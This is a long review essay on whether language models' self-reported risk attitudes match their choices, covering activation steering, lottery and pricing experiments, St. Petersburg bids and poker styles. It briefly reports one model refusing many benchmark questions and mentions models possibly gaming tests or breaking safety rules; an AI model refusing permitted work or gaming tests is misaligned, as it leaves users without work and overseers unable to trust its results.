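Almost any large enough push disturbs a model's answers, so a swing means little by itself. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore compares steering with random vectors of the same size. Kocielnik and colleagues also used random directions, eight per model, and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings. A steering direction passed this control if its average swing was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side. This scaling also makes the models easier to compare. In the card game, the swings were about ten times as spread out in one model as in another, and random directions also moved the more responsive model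 further.

### The balloon task and DOSPERT

The experiment used four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They played the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, each pump earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses whatever it had earned. The player can normally stop and collect at any time, but the models had to name their number of pumps in advance, just as they named a number of cards in the card task. The balloon task's creators, cited in *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, reported that people's risk-taking in the task correlates with their self-reports. However, Frey and colleagues later found almost no correlation between tasks and questionnaires on average.

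The score for each task is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model goes past half of the maximum, which means more than 16 cards in the card game.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races, bungee jumping or disagreeing with an authority figure. Kocielnik and colleagues turned the second questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, into a risk score by adding the scores for openness and extraversion and subtracting those for the other three traits. They took this profile from research on people who take more risks.

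All the DOSPERT items are scored in the same direction, so a model that drifts toward high numbers will look more willing to take risks. This drift affects the Big Five score much less, because 16 of its 44 statements are reverse-scored. A uniform drift toward agreement would change the Big Five score by less than a tenth as much as an equal shift in all five traits would.

### Which directions moved which output

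The researchers built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. *Task instructions* contrasted orders such as "Take maximum risks" with orders to be extremely cautious, or an intention to seek gains with an intention to avoid losses. For *own choices*, the researchers instead sorted rounds of a task by how far the model predicted it would go, then compared its activations in the high and low rounds. *Risk descriptions* portrayed a person who bets large sums or seeks thrills, and *Big Five profiles* portrayed someone outgoing, imaginative and careless without mentioning risk. The table combines these last two families as trait descriptions. Each case is one method applied to one model and scored on one task or questionnaire.

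| Source of the direction | Choices: cases that cleared the control | Choices: median swing | Self-reports: cases that cleared the control | Self-reports: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (Big Five) |

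So pushing a model toward "I am a risk-taker" changed its questionnaire answers and left its play where it was. Raising the dose eightfold didn't help, since the trait directions still moved choices by only 1.3 units or less on average. (The 33.4 for DOSPERT is the shakiest number in the table. Dividing by the random swings made the models more alike on the other three measures but less alike on DOSPERT.)

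The self-report effects don't seem to come only from a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. They also appear on the Big Five score, where such a tendency mostly cancels out, and the direction built from descriptions of risky behaviour was almost unrelated to one built from endorsing DOSPERT's own items. Steering also changes self-ratings on other subjects. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along directions for concepts such as wellbeing, and their numerical self-ratings moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

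The zero out of 40 is harder to interpret because the trait directions may have represented their descriptions poorly. The researchers mostly recorded these directions over neutral text but recorded the task-based ones at the moment of choosing, which could give the task-based directions an advantage in the tasks. To check, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions as ordinary prompts. The prompts' effects were larger by a median factor of 11, but the pattern was similar. With trait descriptions, choices made up a median of 15% of the combined change in choices and self-reports, compared with about half for task instructions.

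That is decent support for the gap, but 15% isn't zero. Even at the highest dose, the thrill-seeking direction had only 7% of its prompt's effect on choices, so the vector clearly lost much of what the text conveys. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that a character description in the prompt cancelled the effect of trait directions on personality answers. A persona that states an attitude to risk can change choices a great deal, as in the foraging game of Okada and colleagues. The steering result therefore shows only that these particular directions have little effect on choices, not that traits have no influence on them.

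### Risk or large numbers

Task instructions moved both self-report and choice, so they seemed to be an exception, but one of them tells the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which is about quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control directions for surface features like this, including one that contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Adding that direction by itself moved the card-game score by 2.9, more than the 1.9 from the direction built on the instruction to take maximum risks.

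They then subtracted from each steering direction everything it had in common with the twelve controls:

$$v\leftarrow v-\sum_i (v\cdot \hat q_i)\,\hat q_i$$

where the q̂ᵢ are perpendicular directions of length one that together cover the controls. After this, the task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18 to 47%), while the own-choice directions kept 74%. The 32% depends on how one averages across models and methods, and another weighting gives 14%. Either way, the remainder didn't clear the control at any dose. The effects on self-report held up better, at about two-thirds of their original size.

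Subtracting "many cards" may also remove part of the risk-taking, though, because players in this game take more risk by turning over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that such cues may express part of the intended strategy. A task in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would better separate risk-taking from choosing larger numbers.

Still, a vector named for one trait can have a larger effect on another. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector meant to adjust how a tool-using model handles risk had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on the measure of risk and 1.29 on how independently the model acted.

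### One attitude to risk or several

The own-choice directions survived the removal of surface cues, but they kept only 7% of their effect (confidence interval 3 to 13%) on the task they didn't come from, so they may not reflect a general attitude to risk. One direction built from balloon choices moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. In log-odds, a change of 1.63 would raise a 10% chance of going past halfway to about 36%, while a change of 0.03 would raise it to 10.3%.

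If one general risk attitude determined play in both games, a direction that strongly affects play in one should have some effect in the other. Taken at face value, the 7% is evidence against a single risk attitude in these models, much as weak correlations between risk tasks are evidence against one in people.

But the way the researchers built the directions may explain much of this. The rounds they compared differ only in the game's terms, such as the number of loss cards and the size of the penalty. A player whose attitude to risk never changes will still flip more cards when the deck is safer. The direction may therefore represent something like "this is a good deck", which gives no reason to expect a model to pump a balloon further or call itself a thrill-seeker. The 7% is good evidence that these directions don't represent a general attitude to risk, but much weaker evidence that the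 models lack one.

The geometry is similarly ambiguous. Directions that changed choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports, and subtracting one set from the other left 92 to 102% of the effects in place. This is consistent with separate representations, but directions that are far apart can also have the same effect. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors several times for the same task, in which a model learns an unnamed mathematical function, and the vectors pointed in quite different directions.

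Wang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that self-report and choice share a cause. They trained a vector, rather than computing it by subtracting averages, until Gemma 3 12B consistently chose the risky option, or consistently the safe one, in a variety of written scenarios. The training did not label the options as risky or safe. With the vector in place, the model also described itself as risky or safe in line with its choices, about as reliably as a model fine-tuned on the same choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in Gemma-2-9B, where a single vector fully reproduced the fine-tuned model's reports of its risk-taking.

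The training rewarded only choices, but the self-reports changed too, which is hard to explain if the two have completely separate representations. Because the training covered many scenarios, a vector that worked in all of them had to capture something they share, which a contrast between decks of cards doesn't require. But choosing between two options described in words is more like answering a questionnaire than naming a number of cards is. Nobody has shown that a vector trained this way also changes play in the card or balloon task.

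*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) also found some transfer. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. They estimated which gambles it favoured and looked for a direction in its activations that tracked those preferences. Adding the direction they found changed the model's choices in four other lottery problems, such as a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. It also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real-world activities were.

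That is more transfer than between cards and balloons, but it doesn't establish a shared attitude. Rating bungee jumping as dangerous is different from being unwilling to do it. The researchers also derived the direction from activations recorded while the model judged in one word how appealing a gamble was, so the direction already contained some self-report. Each layer had its own direction, and the most effective one was at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings.

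Kocielnik and colleagues could move self-report and choice in opposite directions in all four smaller models, so any connection between the two in those models is weak.

### Shared processing and other limits

Directions that are separate where researchers add them may still depend on the same processing in later layers. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by removing directions from the model's activations at every layer, instead of from the steering vector. Removing the own-choice directions this way left only 29% of the task instructions' effect on self-report, whereas removing them from the steering vector had not reduced that effect. The researchers don't interpret this dependence, but it is roughly what one would expect if a single representation fed both self-report and choice by different routes.

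Another possible explanation is that self-report and choice share only the mechanism for producing a numerical answer, and nothing more specific to risk. Removing the twelve surface-cue directions from the model eliminated the effect of steering on self-report, while removing twelve random ones left it nearly intact. But removing the surface-cue directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have damaged that mechanism.

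The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, because steering requires access to activations, which the developers of the strongest models don't offer. Meyer and colleagues found that answering habits are weaker in more capable models but don't disappear, so the gap might differ in a stronger model. Each choice was a single number given in advance, with no feedback or later rounds, which is very different from an agent managing money over weeks.

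Kocielnik and colleagues measured the probability of each possible answer without having the models generate one, so the models didn't play the games. In the card game, valid answers had a combined probability of typically 98%, so the scores should be close to what the models would do. In the balloon task, the combined probability was only 4%. The balloon scores therefore describe what a model would choose in the rare cases where it replied with a bare number, and the 7% transfer figure relies on these scores.

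The halfway mark is also an awkward threshold because in the card game it is 16 cards, about twice as many as a risk-neutral player should flip on average. A model that went from three cards to ten might therefore barely change its score. The score can show whether a push made extreme play more likely, but not how much average payoff a model would give up to avoid risk. Measuring that requires choices between lotteries with known odds and payoffs.

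## Risk attitudes inferred from lotteries and prices

Researchers can estimate a model's risk aversion numerically from its choices between gambles with known odds and payoffs, then compare the estimate with the attitude the model states. The estimate is useful only if it stays about the same when the question changes. A model that is cautious in one format and bold in another has no single risk attitude to report, even if it can describe its own behavior accurately.

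### Three ways to get a number

The most direct method is to offer the model a choice between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. For example, the gamble might pay 20 or nothing with equal probability, with an average of 10. A model that prefers this gamble to a sure 7, but prefers a sure 8 to the gamble, values it at about 7.5. Economists call this value the certainty equivalent, and under CRRA utility it corresponds to a γ of about 0.3.

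In another method, researchers describe investments by their average return and how much the return varies, then estimate how much extra return a model requires to accept extra risk. In a third, they ask for the lowest price at which the model would sell a gamble it owns. A price below the gamble's average payoff suggests risk aversion, and a price above it suggests risk seeking.

If a single risk attitude produces all these answers, a model that picks one gamble over another should also put a higher price on it, and rewording the question shouldn't change either answer.

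### Token scores as preferences

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the investment method on twelve models. Each prompt described two portfolios, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" straight away, without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

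where β measures risk aversion (on a different scale from γ). Compare a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% with one at 6% and 10%. The first offers 4 points more return, but the second term costs it 864β more. A model with β below 0.0046 should therefore prefer the riskier portfolio, and a model with a higher β the safer one.

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster used the scores that a model computes for every possible next token, or fragment of text. If *u* is a token's score and τ is the temperature, the odds of answering "A" over "B" are

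$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\exp\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

Economists have long used the same formula for people. In their random-utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Researchers have to infer a person's fixed values from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly from the seven open-weight models. For the other five models, they mostly estimated the values from repeated answers.

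The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a model generates, including the next word of a nursery rhyme. It doesn't show that a model has economic preferences. That depends on whether the score gaps follow risk and return in a consistent way:

$$u_A-u_B=\kappa(V_A-V_B)$$

Here κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the answer. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. By these estimates, at a temperature of 1 and ignoring the order of the options, Qwen3 8B would choose the riskier portfolio in the example above only about 60% of the time, and Ministral would choose the safer one about 64% of the time. Ministral is more risk averse but has a much smaller κ, so a single choice would be hard to predict even from a perfectly accurate report of its risk attitude.

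### Position, extra options and wording

The models passed the tests of risk and return, all favouring portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. Circular rankings were rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku produced them in about 14% of the relevant tests.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed details that shouldn't affect the choice. When options A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all the probability on one label, whereas a neutral chooser would give each label half. Adding a third portfolio worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. On an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds didn't change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, which corresponds to the odds shifting by a factor of about 15.

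Position bias also affects choices between portfolios that differ, according to the appendix of Buchanan and Foster's paper. They gave the open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, with the order swapped. Where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, the models picked the same position both times in 14% of pairs. The figure rose to 42% when the estimated values of the two portfolios were about equal. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's argument that the bias has no economic consequence because it decides only choices between identical portfolios. The estimates of β average the bias away, but a user who asks only once is still exposed to it.

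Rewording the prompt was more damaging. The table gives β for the same choices under three wordings: the original, a compact list of returns and standard deviations, and full sentences with different verbs.

| Model | Original | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
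| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Putting the numbers in a list is enough to change Llama 3.1 8B from the second most risk-averse of these models to almost risk neutral, so no single description of its general risk attitude could be accurate for both formats. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B hardly change, so a stable report of their risk attitudes is at least possible. Asking for reasoning before the answer also changed β in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, raising it by about a quarter in two and lowering it by over 40% in the other two.

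Training can make the estimate much more orderly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates for the copies were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put both just outside. The copies also treated identical portfolios almost equally. These results are good evidence that the method can recover a risk attitude when there is one. They don't show that the trained attitude carries over to other kinds of risk, or that the copies could describe it.

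### Steady answers that change with the stakes

Most of the models Buchanan and Foster studied are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied newer ones in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* by having them choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble. The basic gamble paid 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) or nothing, and the sure amounts ranged from 5 to 15 tokens.

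GPT-4.1 valued this gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's value counts as risk neutral because the sure amounts rose one token at a time, so a model that turns down a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

Newer models were also steadier. Dozens of rewordings barely moved the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with estimates that differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures show the reverse.)

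Much of this steadiness disappeared when the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, keeping the two outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5 times the average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing to avoid risk at $10 but about 8% of the average payoff at $10 million. The figure rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. CRRA utility implies the same percentage at every scale, so no single γ fits these models. For Opus 5, γ would have to rise from about 0.4 to 1.1.

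Some models' valuations also depended on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 valued the basic gamble at 9.60 when playing for itself and at 7.76 when playing for a person. Opus 5's valuation fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. It is sensible to be more cautious with someone else's tokens, but an accurate self-report would then have to specify who receives them.

In realistic scenarios, a cautious choice may not reflect risk aversion at all. In one of the thirteen scenarios, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 took the 14, explaining that its own autonomy wasn't something to maximise. A model that puts no value on autonomy could make the same choice without being averse to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a model's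 attitude to risk from how much it values what is at stake.

Each model's profile covers how cautious it is on average, how much the setting changes its choices, and whether it switches from the gamble to the sure amount suddenly or gradually. Each model first faced purely numerical gambles, and these choices served as a baseline for isolating the effect of the story. Opus 5 was more cautious than its baseline in nine of the thirteen scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their baselines only when managing a teachers' pension fund, and Sonnet 5 did not depart from its baseline in any scenario.

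Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models look consistent because they calculate each option's average payoff and pick the largest, not because they have a settled temperament. Two other models read 13,538 replies in which a model had passed up the higher average. Most of the older models had usually calculated the average correctly but chose based on the story instead. Among replies that did choose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence relies on the models' explanations, which may not reflect how they decided. If they do, "I maximise the average payoff" would be a more accurate self-report for the newer models than any rating of their boldness.

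Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their profiles, which are based on choices between lotteries, might not predict whether a model will game its tests or break safety rules, but they haven't examined this. They also used only 50-50 gambles, while many of the worst risks involve a tiny chance of disaster. Claude Opus 5.5 was left out because it refused so many questions. It refused the question about autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but 1% of the time when the sure option did.

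### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $40. Both pay $8 on average, so anyone averse to risk should prefer the first. A player with a γ of 0.5, for example, would value the first at $6.40 and the second at $1.60. But since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often choose the safer gamble, which implies risk aversion, and then put a higher price on the riskier one, as if they were risk-seeking.

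*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports this preference reversal for both lotteries and delayed payments. People tended to choose the payment with the shorter delay but to place a higher value on the one with the longer delay.

A preregistered experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. In separate sessions, each model chose between the two gambles, named a selling price for the safer one, and named a selling price for the riskier one, ten times each.

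Let *c* be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons that favour it, counting a tie as half. Since the sessions share no memory, we can treat choices and prices as independent. A randomly drawn choice and price comparison then disagree at the rate

$$d=c(1-v)+v(1-c)$$

The first term covers choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse. If a model chooses the safer gamble in eight of ten sessions, *c* = 0.8. If it prices the safer gamble higher in 30% of comparisons and prices the two equally in 10%, *v* = 0.30 + 0.10/2 = 0.35. The disagreement rate is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59.

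Some of this disagreement may be random. A model that answers every question by tossing a coin has *c* = *v* = 0.5 and a disagreement rate of 50%, with no systematic reversal. It therefore helps to calculate the lowest disagreement rate possible if choices and prices are paired as favourably as possible, which is |*c* − *v*|. This minimum is zero for the coin-tosser. In the example, the safer gamble is chosen 80% of the time but priced higher only 35% of the time, so at least 45% of the choices must disagree with the prices.

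| Average over the four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Unavoidable minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced the inconsistencies, but mostly those that favourable pairing could have removed anyway. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were in the same direction as those usually seen in people. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better, so confusion about the format alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies.

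One explanation is that a request for a price draws attention to the prize, because both are in dollars, while a request to choose draws attention to the odds. Another is that the models picked up the pattern from published descriptions of these experiments. The results are consistent with both explanations.

### Low bids in the St. Petersburg game

A single price can also suggest risk aversion without reflecting any attitude to risk. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each outcome adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite. Yet people typically offer only a small sum to play. The traditional explanation is that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person has. A player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would value the game at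 $4.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay for a lottery. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 gave finite bids, with a median of $10. These bids look about as cautious as those people usually make.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which removed the biggest prizes and cut the average payoff to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that average. Many therefore offered more for the worse game than for the original, which no consistent attitude to risk can justify. For example, a player with a γ of about 0.22, again with no other wealth, would value the original game at $10 and the limited one at about $9.50.

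Other variations had similar effects. When models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, roughly half bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. When the prompt gave models a starting budget of either $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 bid nearly all of it.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can make a human-looking bid through a different mechanism than people use. In the limited game, the model may calculate the average and bid that. The original game has no average it can calculate, so it may bid a number that seems reasonable instead. But the study examined only bids, and the researchers say they can't identify the internal cause. They also took the human pattern from earlier research instead of giving people the same prompts.

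### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' stated principles with their choices more directly. They asked each general question, such as which of two principles one should follow, in eleven phrasings. They then asked models to choose in a specific situation, such as between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100. A variant of that question added that most players had recently taken the gamble.

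Let *p* be the share of phrasings in which a model endorses its preferred principle, and *q* the share of specific choices that follow it. The simpler measure of deviation is |*q* − *p*|. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when a model often does something that it rarely endorsed:

$$D=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 phrasings but follows it in 5 of 10 choices, the simple deviation is 0.32 and the divergence, in base-10 logarithms, is about 0.11.

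On six sets of questions about risk, GPT-4.1 had an average deviation of 0.47 and an average divergence of 0.70, compared with 0.26 and 0.12 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of the gap in deviation comes from one set, on which GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1.00. Without that set, its average would be 0.36. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually declined to take a side on the general questions, though it did make specific choices.

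Some of these deviations may not be contradictions. Endorsing caution in 10 of 11 phrasings doesn't commit a model to taking the sure option 91% of the time. A cautious person can also accept a gamble when the odds are good enough, and the measure would count that as a deviation. The variant about other players is a better test, since their choices don't change the odds or the payoffs. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in sharing games, where models kept more for themselves when the prompt hid the social setting.

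### How much a single statement could match

If a model stated in advance which gamble in each pair it preferred, the statement would be wrong about either its choice or its prices whenever the two disagreed. At the highest reasoning settings in the preference-reversal experiment, they disagreed 30.7% of the time, so any such statements would be wrong about at least 15% of the choices and price comparisons combined. Better self-knowledge wouldn't lower that minimum.

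When a model's self-report fails to predict its choices, the cause is therefore not always poor self-knowledge. A model whose risk aversion depends on the wording, the stakes and the recipient can't sum it up in a single rating like those Kocielnik and colleagues collected. It could still accurately report what it does in each kind of decision, for instance that it chooses the lottery with the likelier win but asks a higher price for the one with the bigger prize. To test such a report fairly, a researcher would have to ask about the same kind of decision that the model will face.

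This explanation doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher average payoff in the basic gamble under almost every wording Mikaelson and colleagues used. If it described itself as cautious about such small gambles, the description would be wrong. To distinguish an inaccurate self-report from inconsistent choices, researchers can first measure how well a model's choices in one version of a task predict its choices in another, then check whether its self-report predicts them as well.

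## Playing styles and risk attitudes assigned by prompt or training

Poker is well suited to testing whether a model's choices are consistent, because the model can play hundreds of hands under the same rules. Its risk attitude can then be measured by how often it makes each type of move, and players already have names for the resulting styles. If a model describes itself as cautious, researchers can check that description against these frequencies. They can also assign a model a style or risk attitude and measure how much it affects the model's moves.

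### A hand of Texas Hold'em

Two players put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is something to win from the start. Everyone then receives two private cards and acts in turn. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it. A player who faces no bet can also check (stay in for free). The dealer then turns up three shared cards, called the flop, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step.

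If all but one player folds, the last one takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the player with the best five-card hand wins, made from any of their two private cards and the five shared ones. In the no-limit version, a player can bet all their chips at any turn. Seats matter a lot, because a player who acts late has already seen what the others did and can enter with weaker cards. The blinds and the order of play therefore rotate around the table after each hand.

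### Tight, loose, passive and aggressive

VPIP, short for "voluntarily put money in pot", is the share of hands that a player enters by choice before the flop. Forced blinds don't count, and neither does a free check. PFR is the share of all hands in which the player raises before the flop. The aggression factor covers the whole hand:

$$\text{AF}=\frac{\text{bets}+\text{raises}}{\text{calls}}$$

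Suppose a player is dealt 100 hands, enters 15 of them (a VPIP of 15%) and raises before the flop in 12 (a PFR of 12%). Over all the betting rounds, it makes 30 bets and raises and 10 calls, so its aggression factor is 30/10 = 3. A second player enters 45 of its 100 hands, raises before the flop in 5, and makes 30 bets and raises and 60 calls, so its aggression factor is 30/60 = 0.5. The first player enters a third as many hands as the second, but its aggression factor is six times as high.

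Poker players call the first style tight-aggressive and the second loose-passive. They also call a loose-passive player a "calling station", and someone who raises with almost anything a "maniac". *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to exploit weak opponents, treats tight-aggressive play as the standard strong style. So "I play aggressively" could accurately describe a player who folds 85% of its hands, and a fair test has to specify which frequency "aggressively" refers to.

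### The models' usual styles

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models at simulated six-player tables. Each player started with 1,000 chips, and the big blind was 10. The prompt assigned no playing style. Copies of a single model filled all six seats for 30 sessions of 100 hands, and then six different models played another 30 sessions together.

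Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised before the flop in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18 to 23% and raised in 6 to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro fell in between. Over 100 hands, chance would typically move an entry rate of 18% by about 4 percentage points and a rate of 45% by about 5, so a single session is usually enough to tell the highest and lowest rates apart.

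*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the same two families at the extremes in two-player matches, with about 180,000 hands per model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest VPIP, at 55.2%, and GPT-5.2 the highest, at 96.4%. Rates run higher with two players because a single opponent is less likely than five to hold a strong hand. A random ordering of the ten models would put Gemini lowest and GPT highest about once in 90 tries. The models were earlier versions than the ones Rong and colleagues used, which suggests that the style may come from the developer's training methods as much as from one release.

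*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) at first appears to be a third confirmation. Seven models played 1,000 hands in short tournaments, with the goal of maximising their chips over the long run. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the tightest, with a VPIP of 14.8%, and GPT-5.4 the loosest, with 32.0%. Aggression factors ranged from 0.69 for Kimi K2 (about three calls for every two bets or raises) to 3.34 for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, with a VPIP of 28.6% and an aggression factor of 2.46.

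But the paper's appendix also lists VPIP by seat, and the two sets of figures can't both be right.

| Model | Overall VPIP | Lowest VPIP in any seat | Highest VPIP in any seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 26% | 71% |
| Kimi K2 | between 21% and 29% | 38% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 21% | 77% |

An overall rate can't be lower than the lowest per-seat rate. By the per-seat rates, Kimi is the loosest model in every seat and GPT-5.4 is the tightest in five of the seven, which would reverse the apparent agreement with Rong and colleagues. Until someone recalculates the figures from the game logs, the evidence for stable differences between models comes from the other two studies.

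### Loose play without a taste for risk

Rong and colleagues describe playing many hands as risk-seeking and playing few as risk-averse. But a player that cares only about average winnings should play every hand that has a positive expected profit, and the number of such hands depends on its skill and its opponents. A player that plays many hands may like risk, overrate its cards, or have noticed that its opponents fold too much.

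The mixed tables show how hard these are to separate. GPT-5.4 entered and raised significantly more hands there than when it played copies of itself, and Gemini significantly fewer. The other four models showed no significant change. Rong and colleagues compare this to social polarisation, but the prompt contained only the current hand, so the models had little chance to learn who they were playing against.

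A simpler explanation is that their strategies didn't change. Among tighter players, GPT-5.4 would more often get its turn before anyone had raised, so it could enter the hand for fewer chips. Gemini would face more raises than it did against copies of itself, so it would fold more often under the same rule.

The researchers also increased the big blind from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips while keeping every player's stack at 1,000. Claude's participation fell by about 4.8 percentage points per step, while Gemini's stayed flat. GPT-5.4's participation fell by only 2.3 points per step, but its pre-flop raising fell by 3.7 points.

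Changes in stack depth could explain why the models seem more cautious as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar pattern with lotteries. In poker, a stack of 1,000 is 100 big blinds at the lowest level and only five at the highest, where an ordinary raise commits a large part of it. Good strategy therefore changes whatever a player feels about risk. Stack depth could also explain the results of a further test, in which a single player started with only 500 or 100 chips. Most models entered fewer hands with the short stack, even though they had fewer chips to lose.

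The frequencies can still help check a self-report about behaviour. We can test whether a player is right to say "I enter about a fifth of my hands at a six-player table" without knowing why the player folds. A claim such as "I dislike risk" is much harder to test with the same data.

### Nobody asked the players

Neither Rong and colleagues nor Singla and colleagues asked the models to describe their own style. Rong and colleagues told the models to return an action without commentary, though Claude sometimes added an explanation. Singla and colleagues collected two or three sentences of reasoning with each move. They scored, for example, whether a bluffing model recognised in its reasoning that its hand was weak, but they did not check whether a model that called itself tight played tightly.

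The prompt would also have spoiled such a comparison, because it displayed each model's own VPIP, PFR and aggression factor at every decision. A model asked about its style could have based its answer on those statistics, and a model shown a VPIP of 33% might have played tighter as a result.

Their scoring of the reasoning should also be treated with some caution. In one annotated example, Kimi is described as "hallucinating" a flush (five cards of one suit), but it was right, because it held the queen and jack of hearts and the shared cards included the four, two and six of hearts.

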